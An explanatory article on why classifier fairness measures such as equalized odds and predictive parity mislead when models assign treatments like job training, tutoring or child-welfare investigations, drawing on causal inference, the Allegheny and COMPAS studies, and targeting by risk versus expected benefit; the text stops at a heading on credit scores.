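# Why fairness measures for classifiers do not carry over to decisions that assign treatments

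## Classifiers, treatment policies and the fairness measures built for classifiers

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies whether data-driven decisions affect groups of people unequally, such as women and men or Black and white defendants. Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of fairness, most of which compare a model's prediction with a known outcome, such as whether a borrower who was predicted to default did so. This comparison works well when the model is used only for prediction. But institutions also use models to decide who gets job training or a drug, and who waits for trial in jail. Such a decision changes the outcome, and nobody learns what would have happened under the other decision. It is then unclear whether the usual measures still mean the same thing and, if they don't, what should replace them.

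These decisions affect many people. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessment tools before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions under physicians' oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

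### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories based on their recorded features. For example, a bank's model might use an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether the applicant will repay a loan. The prediction, written Ŷ, is 1 for "will repay" and 0 for "will default". The true label, Y, is 1 if the applicant actually repays, which is the good outcome here, and 0 if the applicant defaults. Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that Y = 1, and then predict 1 for everyone whose score is above a threshold.

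The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 for whom the classifier predicts 1. In the lending case, it is the share of good payers whom the model predicts will repay. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 for whom the classifier predicts 1. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a prediction of 1 who have Y = 1, such as the share of applicants predicted to repay who do. The base rate of a group is the share of its members with Y = 1.

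The common fairness measures require one or more of these quantities to be the same in every group.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Uses the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people for whom Ŷ = 1 | No |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate | Yes |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | Yes |
| Predictive parity | The positive predictive value | Yes |
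| Calibration within groups | The share with Y = 1 among people with score s, which must be s in each group | Yes |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as improvements on demographic parity. They raise two objections to demographic parity and credit both to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. First, a bank could satisfy it by lending to the same percentage of each group, but to qualified applicants in one and unqualified applicants in the other. This can happen without ill will when the bank has little data on one group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier, one for which Ŷ = Y in every case. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same true label, so it always allows the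 perfect classifier. Equal opportunity is a weaker version for cases where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, and it places no requirement on those who would default.

Some researchers still defend demographic parity. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions, point out that for some decisions everyone prefers the same outcome whatever their label, as nobody wants to be in jail. It may then be reasonable to look at who gets the good decision and ignore the label, especially if the label is a poor measure of what one cares about, as arrest is of crime.

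Predictive parity and calibration reflect the standpoint of the person who has to act on the prediction. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.7 reasonably wants it to mean a 70% chance of repayment for every applicant. A borrower can just as reasonably ask how likely they are to get the loan, given that they would repay it.

Hardt and colleagues call their measures "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and true label Y. An auditor can therefore compute them from a table with those three columns, without access to the model's inner workings, but only if someone can fill in the column for Y.

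### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, a score usually cannot satisfy all of these measures at once. Let p be a group's base rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of its members with Y = 1 and with Y = 0. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group must equal p, so p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ = p, and therefore m₀ = (1 − m₁)·p/(1 − p). The counterpart of equalized odds for scores requires m₁ and m₀ to be the same in both groups. Since p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which means that prediction is perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The same conflict arises for yes-or-no predictions.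 Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group would repay a loan and 20 of 100 in another, that the bank approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, and that 80% of the loans it approves in each group are repaid. In the first group it approves 40 people who would repay and 10 who would default, so the false positive rate is 10 in 50, or 20%. In the second it approves 16 who would repay and 4 who would default, so the rate is 4 in 80, or 5%. Demographic parity fails as well, with approval rates of 50% and 20%. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a score can combine demographic parity with equalized odds only if base rates are equal or the score is of no use for predicting the label.

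The conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of rearrest. (Here the label 1 stands for a bad outcome.) The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that among defendants with a high-risk label, roughly the same proportion of each racial group was rearrested. ProPublica wanted equal false positive rates, and Northpointe wanted predictive parity. Mitchell and colleagues recount that much of the debate that followed was an attempt to reconcile the two findings or to show that one side had picked the wrong measure. Because rearrest rates differed between the groups and the tool was imperfect, it could not have satisfied both measures and also had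 equal true positive rates.

### From prediction to intervention

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute assumed that the purpose of a risk tool is to predict. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) challenged that assumption in *Interventions over Predictions*. American courts have used risk assessments in some form since the 1920s, and the early ones were clinical evaluations that professionals used to find a suitable rehabilitative treatment. Regression models took over in the 1970s and introduced fixed facts such as age and criminal history, which forecast well but which no programme can change. Later tools brought back changeable factors, such as employment and drug use, because practitioners wanted to know what might lower a person's risk. By this account, most tools now in use inform a choice of punishment or treatment. If that is right, a fairness debate confined to forecasting errors leaves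 out what the court then does to the person.

A good predictor can also be a poor target for intervention. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Prins and Reich, in which intensive policing of a neighbourhood produces both more rearrests and more resentment of the police. Risk tools record the resentment as "antisocial cognition", which predicts rearrest fairly well. But therapy aimed at the resentment would not change the number of rearrests, because the policing causes both. Finding out what lowers risk requires studying the effects of interventions, preferably by experiment. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16% of evaluated interventions in US criminal justice had gone through a randomized trial.

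The argument seems strongest where a tool guides the choice of a programme. It is more open to dispute when the choice is only between release and detention, because a judge needs some idea of what a released defendant will do. Barabas and colleagues reply that this choice is also an intervention. They cite evidence that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases reoffending in the long run, so a court that detains people because of a forecast may be adding to the risk it meant to reduce. They recommend causal research in place of risk prediction, and do not offer a new measure of fairness.

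Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, observed that the standard examples of fair classification (lending, criminal risk and school admissions) are really problems of choosing an action. They had trained a model to assign treatments and wanted to test whether it did so fairly, but, they wrote, "Most fairness metrics are designed for evaluating classification, not for intervention." For their test, they adapted a measure from classification and compared how often the model picks the better option for each group. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, still describe most research on fair machine learning as centred on prediction and work on fair treatment assignment as limited.

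### Treatment policies and potential outcomes

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns each person an action based on their recorded features. Statisticians also call it an individualized treatment rule. In the simplest case the actions are 1 for treating and 0 for not treating, where "treatment" can mean a drug, a training course or jail. Such a rule takes in features and outputs a 0 or a 1, just as a classifier does, so it is understandable that people applied the same fairness measures to it. The two differ in what their output can be compared with.

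The standard notation for this, the potential outcomes framework of statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, gives each person one outcome for each action. Y(1) is what would happen to the person with the treatment, and Y(0), the baseline outcome, is what would happen without it. Suppose the treatment is a job-training course and the outcome is 1 (good) if the person has a job six months later and 0 otherwise. There are then four possible pairs of Y(0) and Y(1). A person's pair is their response type, which statisticians call a principal stratum.

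| Response type | Without the course, Y(0) | With the course, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Helped (a responder) | 0: no job | 1: job |
| Harmed | 1: job | 0: no job |
| Succeeds either way | 1: job | 1: job |
| Fails either way | 0: no job | 0: no job |

An employment office can give a person the course or withhold it, but cannot do both, so it records only the observed outcome Y(T), where T is the action it took. If a woman takes the course and finds work, the course might have helped her, or she might have found work anyway, and her file would be the same in either case. If a man does not take the course and stays unemployed, he might have been a responder, or he might have stayed unemployed even with the course. Each file rules out two of the four response types and is consistent with the other two. Classifiers do not face this problem in the same form, because whether a scan shows a tumour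 does not depend on what the model predicted, and a pathologist can in principle check.

More data will not solve the problem. A randomized trial also gives each participant only one of the two actions, so it too leaves half of every pair blank. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, who write about training programmes among other things, distinguish it from the milder gap that researchers on pretrial detention and lending already knew about. A defendant in jail cannot be rearrested on the street, so an analyst can treat the outcome under detention as known and has to guess only at what would have followed release. According to Mitchell and colleagues, prediction-based systems usually make some assumption of this sort. For a training course there is no equivalent shortcut,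 because people find jobs and fail to find them under both actions. (Past treatment also distorts the labels that an institution does record, which is a separate difficulty.)

Averages are another matter. Although nobody can see the effect of the course on one person, researchers can estimate its average effect among people who share the same recorded features. This is the expected benefit, which the technical literature calls the conditional average treatment effect or CATE:

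τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X denotes the recorded features and E an average. When outcomes are 0 or 1, the expected benefit is the share of people with features X whom the treatment helps minus the share it harms. The natural estimate is the success rate among those who received the treatment minus the success rate among similar people who did not.

The estimate is sound only if the two sets of people were similar. Researchers therefore assume unconfoundedness, which means that the recorded features capture everything that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. This holds by design in a randomized trial but is much less certain in ordinary administrative records. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who relies on a person's demeanour, which is not recorded in any database. If caseworkers tend to send the more motivated jobseekers on the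 course, the course will look better than it is. Each kind of person must also have had some chance of receiving either action, since otherwise there is nobody to compare them with. Finally, one person's outcome must not depend on what others receive. Job training may violate this condition if its graduates take vacancies that other jobseekers would have filled.

Under the same assumptions one can estimate what a policy would achieve before anybody puts it into practice. The policy value is the average outcome that a treatment policy π would produce:

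V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

Chen and colleagues describe the usual way to compute it from past records. The method keeps only people who received the action π would have assigned them, and weights each by one over the probability that someone with their features received that action. Suppose π would send everyone of a certain kind on the course, but the office used to send only one in four of them. Each one who went then counts four times, to make up for the three who did not go.

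Liu and colleagues explain that when places are scarce, a policy that maximises this value gives them to the people with the highest expected benefit. Risk-based policies, which act on a forecast, instead give them to the people with the worst expected baseline outcome. The two rankings can differ sharply, because a jobseeker whose prospects are poor without the course may also gain little from it. Employment services have tried both approaches. Austria developed a tool that profiles jobseekers, while an earlier pilot in another study gave some caseworkers a tool that suggested the programme with the best estimated effect. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may decide to help those in greatest need, even if this achieves somewhat less overall, and ask only that it make the choice openly.

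Expected benefit still does not determine how many people of each response type there are. Suppose that among people with certain features, 30% find work without the course and 60% find work with it, so the expected benefit is 0.3. The course might help 30% of them and harm nobody, or it might help 60% and harm 30%, since both cases produce the same success rates. Researchers often rule out the second case by assuming monotonicity, which means that the treatment makes nobody's outcome worse. For a good outcome, the assumption is that Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every person. The share of responders then equals the expected benefit, here 30%, but nobody can tell which individuals they are.

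Kallus and Zhou consider monotonicity reasonable for interventions that give people an additional resource, and it seems plausible for job training. It is more doubtful for supervised release, where a defendant stays out of jail before trial under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues note that closer surveillance can turn up more technical violations and so leave some people worse off. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If the expected benefit is negative in any part of the population, the treatment harms somebody there, but even where the average is positive, the treatment may still harm some people.

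### A job-training example

An invented example allows the measures to be compared on the same numbers. An employment office has 200 jobseekers, 100 in Group A and 100 in Group B, and a policy that sends some of them on a training course. The good outcome is a job within six months. The course harms nobody, so monotonicity holds and only three response types occur. The table shows how many people are of each type and how many of them the policy sends on the course. A real office could not draw up this table because its records would not include people's response types.

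| Response type | Group A: people | Group A: treated | Group B: people | Group B: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | 20 | 12 | 40 | 24 |
| Succeed either way | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Fail either way | 30 | 9 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 31 | 100 | 40 |

The policy treats 31% of Group A and 40% of Group B, so it violates demographic parity by nine percentage points. The office could have calculated this gap itself from the bottom row, because demographic parity depends only on the decisions and the groups. For the same reason, it applies to treatments with the same mathematics. Chen and colleagues define a treatment rule as fair if its assignments are independent of group. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) reports the association between group and assigned programme on a scale from 0 to 1.

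It is harder to say whether the nine-point difference wrongs Group A. Demographic parity doesn't help, because it doesn't account for who stood to gain from the course. The measures that use more than the decision all require a true label, and for a treatment there are several candidates: the observed outcome, the baseline outcome, or whether the person is a responder. Of these, the office has only the observed outcome on file for everyone.

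## Why the observed outcome cannot serve as the true label

Suppose the employment office uses the recorded outcome, whether each person found a job within six months, as the true label. It can then run the usual equalized odds check, with the policy's assignments in place of predictions.

| Observed outcome | Group A: people | Group A: treated | Group B: people | Group B: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
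| Found a job | 62 | 22 (35.5%) | 44 | 28 (63.6%) |
| No job | 38 | 9 (23.7%) | 56 | 12 (21.4%) |

In both groups, the office treats 60% of responders, 20% of people who succeed either way and 30% of people who fail either way. But among people who found a job, the treatment rate is 28 percentage points higher in Group B, so an auditor would probably conclude that the policy favours that group. The gap comes from using the observed outcome as the label, because the office's own decisions affect who finds a job. A responder finds one only if the office sends them on the course, so every responder who found a job was treated. These responders make up 12 of Group A's 62 successes and 24 of Group B's 44. Group B has more of them because it has more responders overall.

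The same thing happens when someone checks a new model against the records of old decisions. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) imagine a school that wants to assign tutors using a model that predicts who will fail an exam. (Here 1 stands for failing, so a false positive is a pupil who passed although the model predicted failure.) Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Say the class has 20 boys and 20 girls, 8 of each would fail without help, and 4 of those 8 boys had a tutor. A model that perfectly predicts failure without help flags 8 boys and 8 girls. In the records, 16 boys passed, and the model flagged 4 of them, so its false positive rate for boys is 25%. For girls the rate is zero. The four apparent errors are the boys who passed only because they had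 a tutor. If the school tried to lower the boys' rate by flagging fewer of them, it would take help away from boys who need it.

In a second version of the example, tutoring takes place at lunchtime and the school assigns it without regard to gender, but the tutor is effective only with boys. The false positive rate is again higher for boys. So for the observed outcome to be a safe label, past treatment must have worked equally well for both groups, as well as being assigned even-handedly.

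The milder problem in lending and bail records is called selective labels. The institution records the outcome only for people who received one of the decisions, so an analyst can see which values of Y are missing. With a treatment such as tutoring, everyone has a recorded Y, but it is Y(1) for people who were tutored and Y(0) for people who were not. The two problems can occur together. Earlier models for child welfare agencies predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home. That outcome exists only for families under investigation, so it does not measure the risk to a child whose family nobody investigates. Coston and colleagues chose a different outcome for that reason.

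### The baseline outcome as the label

Their remedy is to replace the observed outcome with the baseline outcome, Y(0), in every measure that uses a true label. The counterfactual true positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would have the bad outcome without treatment. The counterfactual false positive rate is the share flagged among those who would be fine without it. Counterfactual equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in each group:

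P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = y, group) is the same for every group, for y = 0 and y = 1.

In the tutoring example, the perfect model passes this test because it flags every boy and every girl who would fail without a tutor, and no other students.

Counterfactual equalized odds is easy to confuse with "counterfactual fairness", an older idea that a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one had they been of another race or gender. Coston and colleagues consider that test unsuitable for assigning help. For example, a girl may be likely to fail because her parents or earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treats her as though she had been a boy all along, it may decide that she doesn't need a tutor. Counterfactual equalized odds leaves her gender as it is and varies only the treatment.

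The choice of label also affects how one should build the model. A risk model usually learns from all past cases, so it estimates the chance of a bad outcome under the institution's past practice. This understates the baseline risk of people whom past treatment helped. A decision-maker who relies on the score may then withhold the treatment that made these people look safe. The model can also overstate risk when practice changes. Liu and colleagues mention what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", which overstate defendants' risk because they do not account for recent reforms, such as services that make rearrest less likely. A model of baseline risk avoids both errors by learning only from people who went without treatment, provided that the recorded features account for who was treated and who was not.

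### Estimating error rates that nobody can observe

An evaluator still has to compare the predictions with Y(0), which is missing for everyone who received the treatment. The evaluator could use only untreated people, but they may differ from the rest. In child welfare, for example, agencies are more likely to investigate families with a history of abuse, and these families also have longer files for a model to predict from. Error rates among uninvestigated families may therefore be a poor guide to error rates among investigated ones.

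Coston and colleagues instead use doubly robust estimation, a causal inference technique that combines two imperfect models. It requires the same assumptions as estimating expected benefit, including unconfoundedness, but only for the baseline outcome. The procedure has four steps.

1. Using untreated people only, fit a model μ₀(x) of the probability of the bad outcome given features x.
2. Using everyone, fit a model e(x) of the probability that a person with features x received the treatment. This probability is the propensity score.
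3. For each person, compute a stand-in for the missing baseline outcome: φ = μ₀(X) + [(1 − T)/(1 − e(X))] · (Y − μ₀(X)).
4. In each group, divide the average of Ŷ·φ by the average of φ to get the counterfactual true positive rate, and the average of Ŷ·(1 − φ) by the average of 1 − φ to get the counterfactual false positive rate.

For a treated person, T = 1, so the second term in step 3 is zero and φ is the first model's estimate. For an untreated person, the second term adds the difference between the recorded outcome and that estimate, weighted so that the person also represents similar people who received the treatment.

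Suppose an agency receives 100 calls about families with identical records. It investigates 60 of them, and of the 40 it leaves alone, 20 lead to a further call. The correct baseline risk is 20/40 = 0.5. If the outcome model wrongly gives 0.4 but the propensity score is correct at 0.6, each of the 20 families with a further call contributes a correction of (1 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.5, and each of the other 20 contributes (0 − 0.4)/0.4 = −1. The corrections add up to 10, or 0.1 per family over all 100, which raises the estimate from 0.4 to the correct 0.5. If instead the outcome model is right at 0.5 and the propensity score is wrong, the corrections cancel and the estimate stays at 0.5. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be correct. When both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, but its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it shrinks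 quickly as they improve. The method cannot correct for an influence that nobody recorded, since both models lack that information.

### When equal observed rates imply equal counterfactual rates

An institution might hope to avoid this work by equalizing the observed rates and trusting that the counterfactual ones will follow. Base rates show why this usually fails. In any group,

observed rate of bad outcomes = baseline rate − net share of people whom past treatment rescued.

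In the job-training table, 50 people in Group A and 80 in Group B would be out of work without the course. The course gets 12 and 24 of them into work, so the office sees 38 and 56 people out of work. Two groups with equal observed rates have equal baseline rates only if past treatment prevented the outcome for the same net share of each group.

Coston and colleagues prove an exact condition of this kind for base rates, for predictive parity and for equalized odds. For equalized odds, the condition is a long equation in which several terms must cancel, and they see no reason to expect that by chance. They also give simpler conditions that guarantee the cancellation. The groups must have the same observed rate of the bad outcome and the same baseline rate. Past decision-makers must have treated the groups equally often among people with the same prediction and the same baseline outcome. The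 combination of prediction, past treatment and outcome under treatment must also be independent of group. Groups that meet all these conditions hardly differ in any way that matters for the decision. Coston and colleagues think this is unlikely in child welfare and criminal justice, where research suggests that some races receive more intervention at the same level of risk. The theorems hold even if unrecorded factors influenced treatment, because they describe true rates, not estimates.

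A simulation tested how much damage a correction can do, using 100,000 artificial cases with both potential outcomes known. The two groups had the same baseline risk, averaging 40%, and the treatment cut each person's risk by nine-tenths. But 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. A model of baseline risk was then adjusted with a standard method that equalizes observed error rates. False negatives were measured by averaging one minus the risk score over people who had the bad outcome, so a higher number means that the model missed more of the need.

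| False negative rate | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The model satisfied counterfactual equalized odds before the correction. The correction removed a gap of 0.02 between the groups' observed rates but created a gap of 0.06 between their counterfactual rates. It also made the model worse at detecting need in both groups, especially in the group that had received less treatment. These numbers come from a case with a very effective treatment and a large difference in access to it. The distortion should be smaller with a weaker treatment or more equal access.

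Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, varied the strength of the treatment in a similar example about tutors. Minority pupils need tutors more often than majority pupils do, and so far those who need one have also been more likely to get one (60% against 40%). The model satisfies ordinary equalized odds because in both groups it flags 80% of pupils who failed and 10% of pupils who passed. It therefore flags only 10% of the pupils who passed because they had a tutor, and these pupils make up a larger share of those who need a tutor in the minority than in the majority. If tutoring always works, the model flags 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 38% of the minority pupils who need a tutor and 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 52% of the majority pupils who do. A school that assigned tutors by this model would cut the minority's access from 60% to 38% and raise the majority's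 from 40% to 52%. In this example, minority pupils who need a tutor become less likely to get one than before whenever tutoring works for more than about half of those who need it.

### The Allegheny County study

Coston and colleagues also used real records of more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call had over 1,000 features, which covered the allegations, the call workers' own ratings of danger, and county records on everyone involved. The workers decide whether to open an investigation, and the baseline is not to open one. The bad outcome is another referral to the hotline within six months. The researchers trained one model on the observed outcomes of all calls and a second, which estimated baseline risk, on only the calls that nobody investigated.

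The doubly robust evaluation showed that the baseline-risk model ranked families more accurately and gave well-calibrated probabilities, although the first model had looked better against the observed outcomes. The first model understated the risk because investigations had prevented some of the referrals. The baseline-risk model was also well calibrated for both Black and white families when judged by estimated baseline outcomes. It was poorly calibrated by race against the observed outcomes because the agency was more likely to investigate calls about Black families, and those investigations reduced later referrals.

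Because nobody can look up the true baseline outcomes, one check compares the models' scores with what social workers later did. Removing a child from home is the most serious step, so those families should have had high scores at the start. If each model selected half of the calls for investigation, which is about the current rate, the first model would miss nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, whereas the baseline-risk model would catch 73% of them. This check assumes that social workers recognise danger well, and any bias in their decisions would affect it. But it does not rely on the doubly robust calculation, and it also favours the baseline-risk model.

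The Allegheny study is good evidence that observed outcomes can mislead people about risk and about calibration by race. It did not test a fairness correction on these records, because base rates and error rates were already similar across races, so the finding that a correction can harm the less-treated group rests on the theorems and the artificial data.

### Adjusting an existing tool, and the cost

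Mishler and colleagues developed a way to make an existing tool satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, at least approximately. They adapted a method that Hardt and colleagues had proposed for ordinary equalized odds, which leaves the tool as it is and changes some of its predictions at random. The method needs four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original prediction. Let θ₀ be the probability that a person whom the tool rated low-risk ends up with a high-risk label, and θ₁ the same probability for a person whom it rated high-risk. If the tool's counterfactual false positive rate in a group is f, the new rate is

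θ₀(1 − f) + θ₁f.

The false negative rates and the total number of errors are also linear in these probabilities, so linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find the four values that produce the fewest errors while keeping the gaps between groups below a chosen limit. The user can count false negatives as worse than false positives, or the reverse. The calculation uses doubly robust estimates of the error rates. Afterwards, the adjustment needs only a person's group and original prediction, so an authority could apply it to a commercial product without seeing how the product works.

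A test of the approach used the COMPAS scores of 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The treatment is jail, defined as more than three days in custody after arrest, and the baseline outcome is whether a defendant would reoffend within two years if released. The test allowed gaps of up to five percentage points.

| Counterfactual error rate | Black defendants: before | Black defendants: after | White defendants: before | White defendants: after |
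|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 43% | 39% | 24% | 42% |
| False negative | 30% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The procedure changed 9% of all predictions and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%. It relabelled 9% of high-risk Black defendants as low-risk and 23% of low-risk white defendants as high-risk, choosing them at random within each category. As a result, white defendants who would not reoffend became far more likely to be labelled high-risk. Exact equality would have required changing almost 20% of predictions and raised the error rate to about 40%. In a simulation that started with larger gaps, exact equality raised the error rate from 24% to 34%. The COMPAS analysis is meant only as an illustration, because it used few features (gender, age, prior crimes and the severity of the charge) and it was unclear whether unconfoundedness was plausible.

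The method had a different problem on the Allegheny records. The predictor there was already nearly fair, so the experiment used a strict fairness limit of one percentage point and varied the relative weight of false negatives and false positives. When false negatives counted more than twice as much as false positives, the adjusted tool labelled every family high-risk. When false positives counted more than one and a half times as much as false negatives, it labelled almost every family low-risk. A tool that gives everyone the same label satisfies counterfactual equalized odds perfectly but is useless to a call worker. The paper recommends building the constraint into the training of a new model when there is no existing tool to preserve.

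A fair prediction may also fail to produce a fair decision. If a score has equal error rates across groups, the decisions will too if officials rely only on the score and on other information that is unrelated to group and score among people with the same baseline outcome. Mishler and colleagues cite evidence that judges have little faith in such scores and that the tools can have little effect on their decisions.

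### Models that change the outcomes they predict

When officials do follow a tool, their decisions alter the outcomes in next year's records, and a harmful tool can then appear to be working well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example from medicine. A cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and patients with fast-growing tumours do worse on average. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients who gain most from it.

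In an invented example, the centre used to treat everyone, and 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 30 of the second group survive. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because 20 more patients with fast-growing tumours have died.

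Conversely, a tool that directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients will make its own predictions wrong, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then for every kind of patient the treatment either stayed the same or had no effect, so the model made no difference to anyone's health. The proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, so they show what can happen, but not how often.

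*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical example, involving ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital reserves ECMO for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%, and the model places people with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant below that line. Their survival may then get worse because they never receive the therapy, and the hospital would not notice if ECMO had improved enough to be worthwhile for them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, warns that self-fulfilling loops can entrench bias against marginalised groups. An audit based on observed outcomes could miss this bias, since a group's poor results would seem to confirm the predictions.

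The most direct way to find out whether a tool helps is to randomize access to it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model's predictions to some caregivers but not others, then compare their patients' outcomes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a deployed model resembles a policy intervention, and that evaluators should examine its effect on people's decisions as well as its accuracy. It adds that a trial's design can influence how strongly judges respond to the tool, and so distort the estimated effect. An accurate tool may also achieve very little. Liu and colleagues cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on how students fared.

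### Risk without help and benefit from help

The baseline outcome removes the distortion that past treatment causes, but it identifies only who will fail without help, and some of those people will fail with help too. In the job-training example, the people with a bad baseline outcome are the responders and those who fail either way. The policy treats 21 of these 50 people in Group A (42%) and 36 of 80 in Group B (45%). Among people who would find a job without the course, it treats 20% in each group, so it comes close to satisfying counterfactual equalized odds. The three-point gap exists because the office treats responders more often, and they make up half of the baseline failures in Group B but only 40% in Group A.

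A different policy could satisfy the measure exactly and be much worse. Suppose the office treated all 20 responders in Group A and none of the people there who fail either way. In Group B it treated 32 of the people who fail either way and no responders. Both rates would be 40%, and the office could keep the rate for people who would succeed anyway at 20%. The course would then get jobs for 20 people in Group A and for nobody in Group B. (Principal fairness, which compares treatment rates within each response type, would detect this.)

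The weakness would matter less if the people at greatest risk were also the ones who gained most from treatment. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested that idea with data from a field experiment at the City University of New York. In 2017 the university randomly chose half of 25,167 students at three community colleges to receive texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Random assignment made it possible to estimate what would have happened if the university had chosen recipients by some other rule.

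Each rule sends reminders to half of the students. With no reminders, 36.5% would apply on time. If the university picked the students least likely to apply on their own, the share would rise only to about 38.5%, which is worse than picking at random (just under 40%). If it picked those with the highest estimated benefit, the share would be 41.2%, achieving 68% of the gain from reminding everyone. The best rule achieved about 75% of that gain. It used each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder and assumed that a reminder shifts the log-odds of applying by the same amount for everyone, which implies that students with intermediate chances benefit most. A likely explanation is that a text message can prompt a student to apply if they are already close to doing so, but does little for one who is far from it.

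Results may differ for other treatments. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, analysed five randomized trials: grants to very poor families in India, an American job-training programme, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, although the estimates were imprecise. The job-training trial showed no visible relationship between risk and benefit. Selecting people by risk tended to do better than selecting at random, but the difference was within the margin of error in every trial. Selecting by estimated benefit was clearly better than selecting by risk only in the Tennessee trial, apparently because the other datasets were too small or contained too little information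 to predict who would benefit.

The study then simulated a much more accurate estimate of benefit by using people's actual outcomes in the ranking. Selection by benefit now did clearly better than selection by risk in all five trials, and it usually still did better when the estimates were fairly biased. For selection by risk to do better, a policymaker would typically have had to count a high-risk person about four and a half times as much as a low-risk person. No institution has such information when it decides, so this result is best read as an upper limit on what better data could achieve. For now, a risk score may be the best guide many agencies have, even if they care about expected benefit.

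Whether counterfactual equalized odds is the right measure depends on what the treatment is for. Child welfare call workers must open an investigation when a child appears to be in danger, whatever its chance of success, so baseline risk is close to what they are legally required to judge. Coston and colleagues say their measures are most relevant where officials want to intervene in the riskiest cases, and suggest other measures for choosing the people most responsive to treatment. An employment office with 71 places on a course is more likely to want those places to lead to jobs. It cannot use counterfactual equalized odds to check whether one group is losing jobs that the course could have helped its members get, because the measure counts treating someone the course would help the same as treating someone it cannot help.

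## When equal selection or error rates leave a group worse off

The course in the job-training example harms nobody, so sending the wrong people on it wastes places but leaves no jobseeker worse off. Other treatments, such as loans, can do harm. A borrower who defaults has a lower credit score than before and may find it harder to borrow again. If a bank satisfies a fairness measure by lending more to a disadvantaged group, some of the extra loans may go to people who are likely to default, and the group's average score can fall. Demographic parity and equal opportunity would not reveal this, since they measure only who gets a loan, not what happens to the borrowers afterwards.

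### What a loan does to a credit score

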